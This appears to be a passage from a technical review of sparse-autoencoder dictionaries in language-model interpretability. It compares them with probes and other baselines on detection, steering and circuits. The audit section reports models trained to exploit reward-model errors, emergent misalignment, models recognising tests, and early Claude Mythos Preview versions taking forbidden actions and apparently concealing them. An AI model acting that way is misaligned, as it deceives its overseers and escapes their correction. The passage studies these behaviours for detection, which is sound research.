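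An earlier Anthropic study reported a slight advantage on one data set for dictionary probes that used each atom's largest weight anywhere in the text instead of its weight at the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this method on 60 data sets, and the dictionary probes won 19.6 per cent of the time, up from 2.2 per cent. They then extended the ordinary probes to the whole text too, with a learned attention weight for each token, and the dictionary probes' win rate fell to 8.7 per cent. A post about the study, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes this as a recurring pattern in which early gains disappeared once the researchers had worked hard on the baseline.

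The study also casts doubt on reconstruction as a measure of progress. At the same sparsity, newer kinds of sparse autoencoder reconstruct activations better and do less damage in the replacement test. But across eight kinds released over about 14 months, Kantamneni and colleagues found only a slight, statistically insignificant upward trend in probing accuracy.

Atoms did help them find faults in the data. One atom responded to ungrammatical sentences and often conflicted with the labels in CoLA, a standard test of grammatical judgement. When three language models classified 1,000 CoLA sentences, their majority vote differed from 25 per cent of the labels. In a data set of human and AI writing, an atom for punctuation separated the two classes well because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. The researchers later found that ordinary logistic regression revealed both problems. Atoms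 still had a practical advantage because public websites already describe them, and a dictionary can reveal several separate clues, whereas a single probe gives only one direction.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested dictionaries on the task of recognising when a user wants help with something harmful. Some of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, wordings meant to make a model ignore its safety training. Some harmless prompts looked dangerous, such as a request to count the words in a harmful instruction. The team trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources, with jailbreaks and disguises absent from the training set.

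On the unfamiliar prompts, an ordinary linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 0.999. Probes on around 20 dictionary atoms did distinctly worse, although they fitted the training data almost perfectly. Further training of the dictionaries on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap. Probes on single atoms could not even fit the training data. Researchers had expected probes on a few atoms to do well on the unfamiliar prompts, because such probes should rely on the important concepts and ignore accidental patterns.

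The team also trained linear probes on the reconstructions. On new prompts of a familiar kind, these probes scored only about 0.002 lower than probes trained on the original activations. On unfamiliar prompts, they scored 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower with the chat-trained dictionary. The reconstruction error therefore contained information about harmful intent, and losing it mattered most on unfamiliar prompts. An overseer who tested the reconstructions only on familiar prompts would have missed this.

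Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the method or the task was at fault. The model might not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would do badly. The dictionary might also lack some of the relevant atoms, or have atoms for accidental patterns that are just as clear as the atoms for real patterns.

After these results, the team stopped prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders but kept them as a tool. The probing experiment was only one reason. Other groups had published negative results on steering and on removing dangerous knowledge from models, and the few successes with proper comparisons mostly involved narrow tasks. The team argued that if dictionaries were a big step forward, convincing uses should not have been so hard to find.

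The comparison was slightly unfair to the dictionaries, because they had helped clean the data. An atom that seemed to respond to question marks was among the best at separating the classes, which revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions. Without this discovery, the linear probe would presumably have learned to rely on question marks as well.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment tests the wrong claim. Even a dictionary that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not give probes that generalise better, because a classifier based on a few concepts isn't guaranteed to generalise better. He would prefer tests in which a person reads the atoms' descriptions and decides which atoms a classifier may use. Another reader in the exchange added that a model's own concept of harm may differ from the one in the data set.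 An atom that captured the model's concept would then perform worse than a probe fitted to the labels, even though it would describe the model better.

One of the DeepMind researchers replied that overseers need to detect harmful intent, so a method that can't find it has a practical weakness whatever the reason. He would have accepted slightly worse performance, but the large gap suggested to him that the dictionary had not found the right concepts. Marks's objection is a good reason not to infer from this experiment that the atoms are false. But it doesn't help someone who has labelled examples and wants a detector, because the linear probe performs better and takes less compute.

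### Steering

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for steering as well as detection. For each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models, they took 500 concepts from published descriptions of dictionary atoms, so every concept had an atom described as representing it. A language model wrote 144 training examples per concept for the other methods.

In the steering test, the Gemma model answered ordinary instructions while each method pushed it towards a concept. A second model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept (c), how well it followed the instruction (i) and how fluent it was (f). The combined score is their harmonic mean, 3/(1/c + 1/i + 1/f), so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the combined score 0, so a method gains nothing by filling its answer with the concept until the answer stops making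 sense.

Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering, with an average score of about 0.89, compared with about 0.24 for the difference in means and about 0.17 for the dictionary atoms. At detection, the difference in means had an average AUC of about 0.94 and the atoms about 0.70. Wu and colleagues also trained a single direction per concept for both steering and detection. These directions were competitive with the best methods on both tests, so steering by adding a direction can work much better than it did with the atoms.

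Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that poor labels and a poor choice of atoms caused part of this failure. They matched atoms for Gemma 2 9B with the tags that users of the website Stack Exchange had put on their posts, such as "baseball". An atom matched a tag if the share of a post's tokens on which it was active predicted the tag well. They then dropped atoms that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, kept the 50 best pairs of atom and tag, and chose a steering strength for each pair separately. These atoms steered the model almost as well as LoRA, an inexpensive form of fine-tuning, but not as well as prompting. (Prompting has an advantage here, because developers train such models to follow instructions.)

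This is good evidence that some dictionary atoms steer well and that published descriptions are a poor way to find them. It is weaker evidence about typical atoms, because the procedure kept only the most promising ones. The procedure also used thousands of labelled posts, and anyone with labelled examples of a concept could compute a difference in means instead.

### Fifteen dictionaries for one behaviour

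Most comparisons use only one or a few dictionaries, so a bad result may be due to chance. In *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained 15 dictionaries for the same layer of AION-1, a network that estimates properties of galaxies such as brightness and distance. Its inputs include an image and a map that marks where a survey's software detected objects. When Kendiukhov moved the map by 25 pixels without changing the image, the network's estimate of a galaxy's brightness typically fell by 79 per cent.

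To test whether a direction in the activations carried this effect, Kendiukhov subtracted the average activation with displaced maps from the average with correct maps. Adding that difference back should repair the estimate. For comparison, Kendiukhov built other directions from the dictionary atoms that were much more active with a correct map than with a displaced one, and scaled all the directions to the same length. In the table, 0 per cent means the estimate stayed at its damaged value and 100 per cent means it returned to normal.

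| Direction | Share of the damage repaired |
| --- | --- |
| Random | 13.4% |
| Worst dictionary | 26.0% |
| Median dictionary | 52.2% |
| Difference in means | 64.3% |
| Principal components | 68.1–73.4% |
| Best dictionary | 74.7% |

All 15 dictionaries beat the random direction, so their atoms captured something real. But 13 did worse than the difference in means, and only one beat principal components. The results also depended heavily on the random starting values. Three dictionaries with 2,048 atoms that differed only in those values repaired 62.8, 63.9 and 45.5 per cent.

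Reconstruction quality did not help identify the good dictionaries. The most accurate dictionary left 2.3 per cent of the variance unexplained and repaired 53.5 per cent of the damage. The one that worked best for steering left 6.7 per cent unexplained, and only about a tenth of its atoms were ever active.

The task suited the difference in means because Kendiukhov already knew which two conditions to compare. It also covered only one behaviour, in a network that does not process language. The variation between runs is a more general concern, because a researcher who trained only one dictionary could have reported either a success or a failure.

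### Other algorithms on the same activations

Some of these failures might be due to the sparse autoencoder rather than to dictionary learning itself. But the scaled-up K-SVD algorithm only matched sparse autoencoders, and the Stanford AI Lab post suggests that both may be close to the best possible results for the problem as stated. If so, better optimisation won't help much and researchers need to change the problem.

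Semi-non-negative matrix factorisation writes a matrix of activations as A ≈ DZ, where the weights in Z cannot be negative but the entries of D can have either sign. In *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2025), Shafran, Geiger and Geva applied it to the neurons inside MLP layers, making each atom a combination of a few neurons that tend to be active together. On Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, their atoms steered the models better than sparse autoencoders or the difference in means, a baseline that few unsupervised methods have beaten. The result suggests that it helps to tie atoms to units the network itself computes with.

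Bhalla and colleagues found that some concepts, such as days of the week, lie along curves that no single direction can represent. A block-sparse dictionary therefore uses small groups of directions as its atoms. To encode an activation, it computes the weights within every group and keeps the k groups with the longest weight vectors. If k is 1 and two groups have weights (3, 4) and (4.5, 0), it keeps the first because its length is 5, even though the second has the largest single weight. One group can then represent a whole circle of colours, with a pair of weights giving the position on the circle.

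*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) introduced this version for image models. One of its tests measured how many bits it takes to describe the activations to a given accuracy. The main design needed the fewest bits with groups of two to four directions, but nearby group sizes needed only slightly more, so the exact best size is uncertain.

In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) tested the method on planted features. They placed 64 straight lines and 64 curved shapes, such as circles and helices, in a 128-dimensional space and added four of them together to make each example. The scores below are the share of a feature's variation that the best-matching atom or group captured, averaged over features.

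| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse autoencoder, single atoms | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Sparse autoencoder, atoms grouped afterwards | 0.60–0.65 | 0.41–0.59 |
| Block-sparse dictionary | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping an ordinary dictionary's atoms after training, roughly as Bhalla and colleagues proposed, made up much of the difference when the features were independent. It worked less well when features tended to occur together, because atoms from different features then appeared to belong to the same group.

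The block-sparse dictionary split some features between two groups even under the most favourable conditions, with exactly as many groups as features and with the number of active groups and their size matched to the data. Jerpelea and Ananthram changed the selection rule so that overlapping groups competed for each example, which raised the share of well-recovered features from 0.77 to 0.90 on the correlated data. In real image models, they found that most features were spread over several groups, and they had to remove quite a few groups at once to see an effect.

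Both studies used image models, and the case for language is less clear. TechTalks' *Why Goodfire’s block-sparse featurizers are a breakthrough in AI interpretability* reports that ordinary dictionaries may suit language better, because words and grammatical rules are more discrete than light or shape. But Bhalla and colleagues found curves in Llama, which show that this is not true of every concept. Grouping directions also brings back the rotation ambiguity of low-rank models.

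### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

Researchers adopted dictionaries largely because they thought a language model's computations were spread over too many neurons to follow. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to choose a verb that agreed with its subject in sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", which can continue with "does" but not "do". For circuits of different sizes, the team set everything outside the circuit to its average value and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. For example, if the preference is 4 in the full model, 0 with everything averaged and 3.6 with everything outside the circuit averaged, the circuit accounts for 90 per cent of the preference.

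About 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of the preference, and circuits built from dictionary atoms were no smaller. Arora and colleagues give two reasons why earlier comparisons favoured dictionaries. First, those studies treated the outputs of an MLP layer as its neurons. These outputs mix the neurons together, and circuits made from the outputs were about 100 times larger. Second, the studies used a noisier method for estimating how much each unit matters. A better method closed the remaining gap.

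Circuits built from atoms have a reconstruction error that circuits built from neurons don't. Researchers often include this error in the circuit as a component that nobody can interpret. Arora and colleagues did this, and atoms still did no better than neurons, even though the error term contributed some of the circuit's performance.

The team also repeated an Anthropic study of how a model answers questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Anthropic had used transcoders and found groups of atoms for the steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin. In Llama, Arora and colleagues found 257 important neurons. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and these fell into the same six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing any group except "state" changed the model's top answer in the way the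 group's description suggested.

This is strong evidence that researchers do not need a dictionary to get a small circuit. It is weaker evidence that neurons are readable, because the team selected the 23 neurons by hand, and they acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They ask anyone who proposes a new dictionary method to compare it with plain neurons.

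### Audits and misbehaving models

In safety work, investigators usually suspect that something is wrong with a model and want to find out what, without a named concept and labelled examples to begin with. Several investigations of this kind have used dictionaries.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes an exercise at Anthropic in which researchers deliberately gave a language model a hidden objective. They taught it about the supposed errors of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model learned a general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models liked, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams that knew nothing of this examined the model for anything worrying, and three discovered the hidden objective. The organisers knew these teams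 were right because they had planted the objective themselves.

The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and searched the training data. With a dictionary, investigators could see which atoms were active when the model behaved oddly and find training documents that activated the same atoms. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

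Other methods also worked. Marks, who helped lead the exercise, later wrote that semantic search, which finds documents by their meaning, was a good baseline. He took this as a sign that investigators can understand training data without looking inside the model more easily than he had thought. The exercise is good evidence that dictionaries can lead an auditor to a hidden objective, but not that they were necessary. The auditors also had an unusual advantage, because the training documents described the objective in plain words.

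Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code or wrong health advice, sometimes makes it behave badly on unrelated topics, an unintended effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI compared how active the atoms of a GPT-4o dictionary were before and after such fine-tuning. They then steered the model with the atoms whose activity had increased most.

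One atom with a particularly strong effect was most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them behave better. These results are much stronger evidence than the label alone, because they show that the atom affects the models' behaviour.

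Simpler methods led to similar findings. After fine-tuning, the written reasoning of OpenAI's reasoning models sometimes included references to a bad persona. Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), used a difference in means on a Qwen model to find a single direction whose removal greatly reduced the misbehaviour, even in models fine-tuned on other data. But they had to collect misaligned and aligned answers first, and their method didn't explain what the direction meant. With the dictionary, OpenAI's researchers did not have to think of personas beforehand, and the texts associated with the atom suggested its meaning.

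Some of Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany its new models, also describe work with dictionaries. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 2025, Anthropic looked for atoms whose activity on prompts designed to provoke misbehaviour increased over training. Several of the atoms with the largest increases were related to fake or suspicious content, which suggested that the model was learning to recognise tests. Suppressing this recognition made the model misbehave more often, which supports this interpretation, though atoms did no better in that experiment than a direction derived from contrasting prompts. Researchers could also have suspected this without a dictionary, because the model often wrote that it thought it was being tested.

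The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes rare episodes in which early versions of the model took forbidden actions and appeared to cover them up. Atoms associated with concealment and with avoiding suspicion were active during these episodes. Anthropic took this as evidence that the model represented its own actions as deceptive, even where its written reasoning was ambiguous. The actions were visible without a dictionary, and the atoms helped interpret them. This interpretation is harder to verify than a planted objective, because an atom for concealment may also be active when a model only reads or thinks about concealment.

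### The case for discovery

Defenders of dictionaries can accept most of these comparisons. A probe or a difference in means needs labelled examples of something that people already know to look for, so it can't be built for a failure that nobody has imagined. A dictionary needs no labels, so it can reveal an atom for question marks or toxic characters before anyone suspects that it matters. The DeepMind researcher who debated with Marks also thought that dictionaries were best used for discovery and generating hypotheses.

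This defence is more modest than the original hope of listing all of a model's concepts. Another DeepMind researcher in the discussion compared sparse autoencoders with clustering, which is useful for exploring data but isn't expected to find the one correct way to divide it. He was unsure whether sparse autoencoders generate better hypotheses than methods that use only a model's outputs, and those methods don't require training a dictionary first.

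Marks sees more promise in using dictionaries when overseers know what they are worried about but have no data that isolate it. He attributes only about 35 per cent of the expected value of interpretability to finding unanticipated problems, and most of the rest to these cases. For example, a model's answers might reflect what it believes to be true or what it expects people to believe. If the two agree in every example that people can label, no probe trained on those examples can separate them. A dictionary might still have a different atom for each, and a person who could read the atoms could remove the one for what the model expects people to believe.

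Marks and his colleagues had tried a simple version of this with a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and had learned to rely on gender. They removed the atoms that seemed to be about gender, without using gender labels, and the classifier relied on gender less. Other researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks became less confident that his method would succeed on harder problems, but he still thinks it addresses a problem that almost no other technique can. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the problem would arise often in practice if developers put as much effort into creating suitable data as interpretability would require.

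Discovery also suffers the most from missing atoms. An investigator can test a suspicious atom by steering the model or writing new prompts, but has much less to go on when no atom looks suspicious, because the dictionary may have missed the relevant feature. Most of the dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues trained on planted features of uneven frequency recovered fewer than one in ten of those features.
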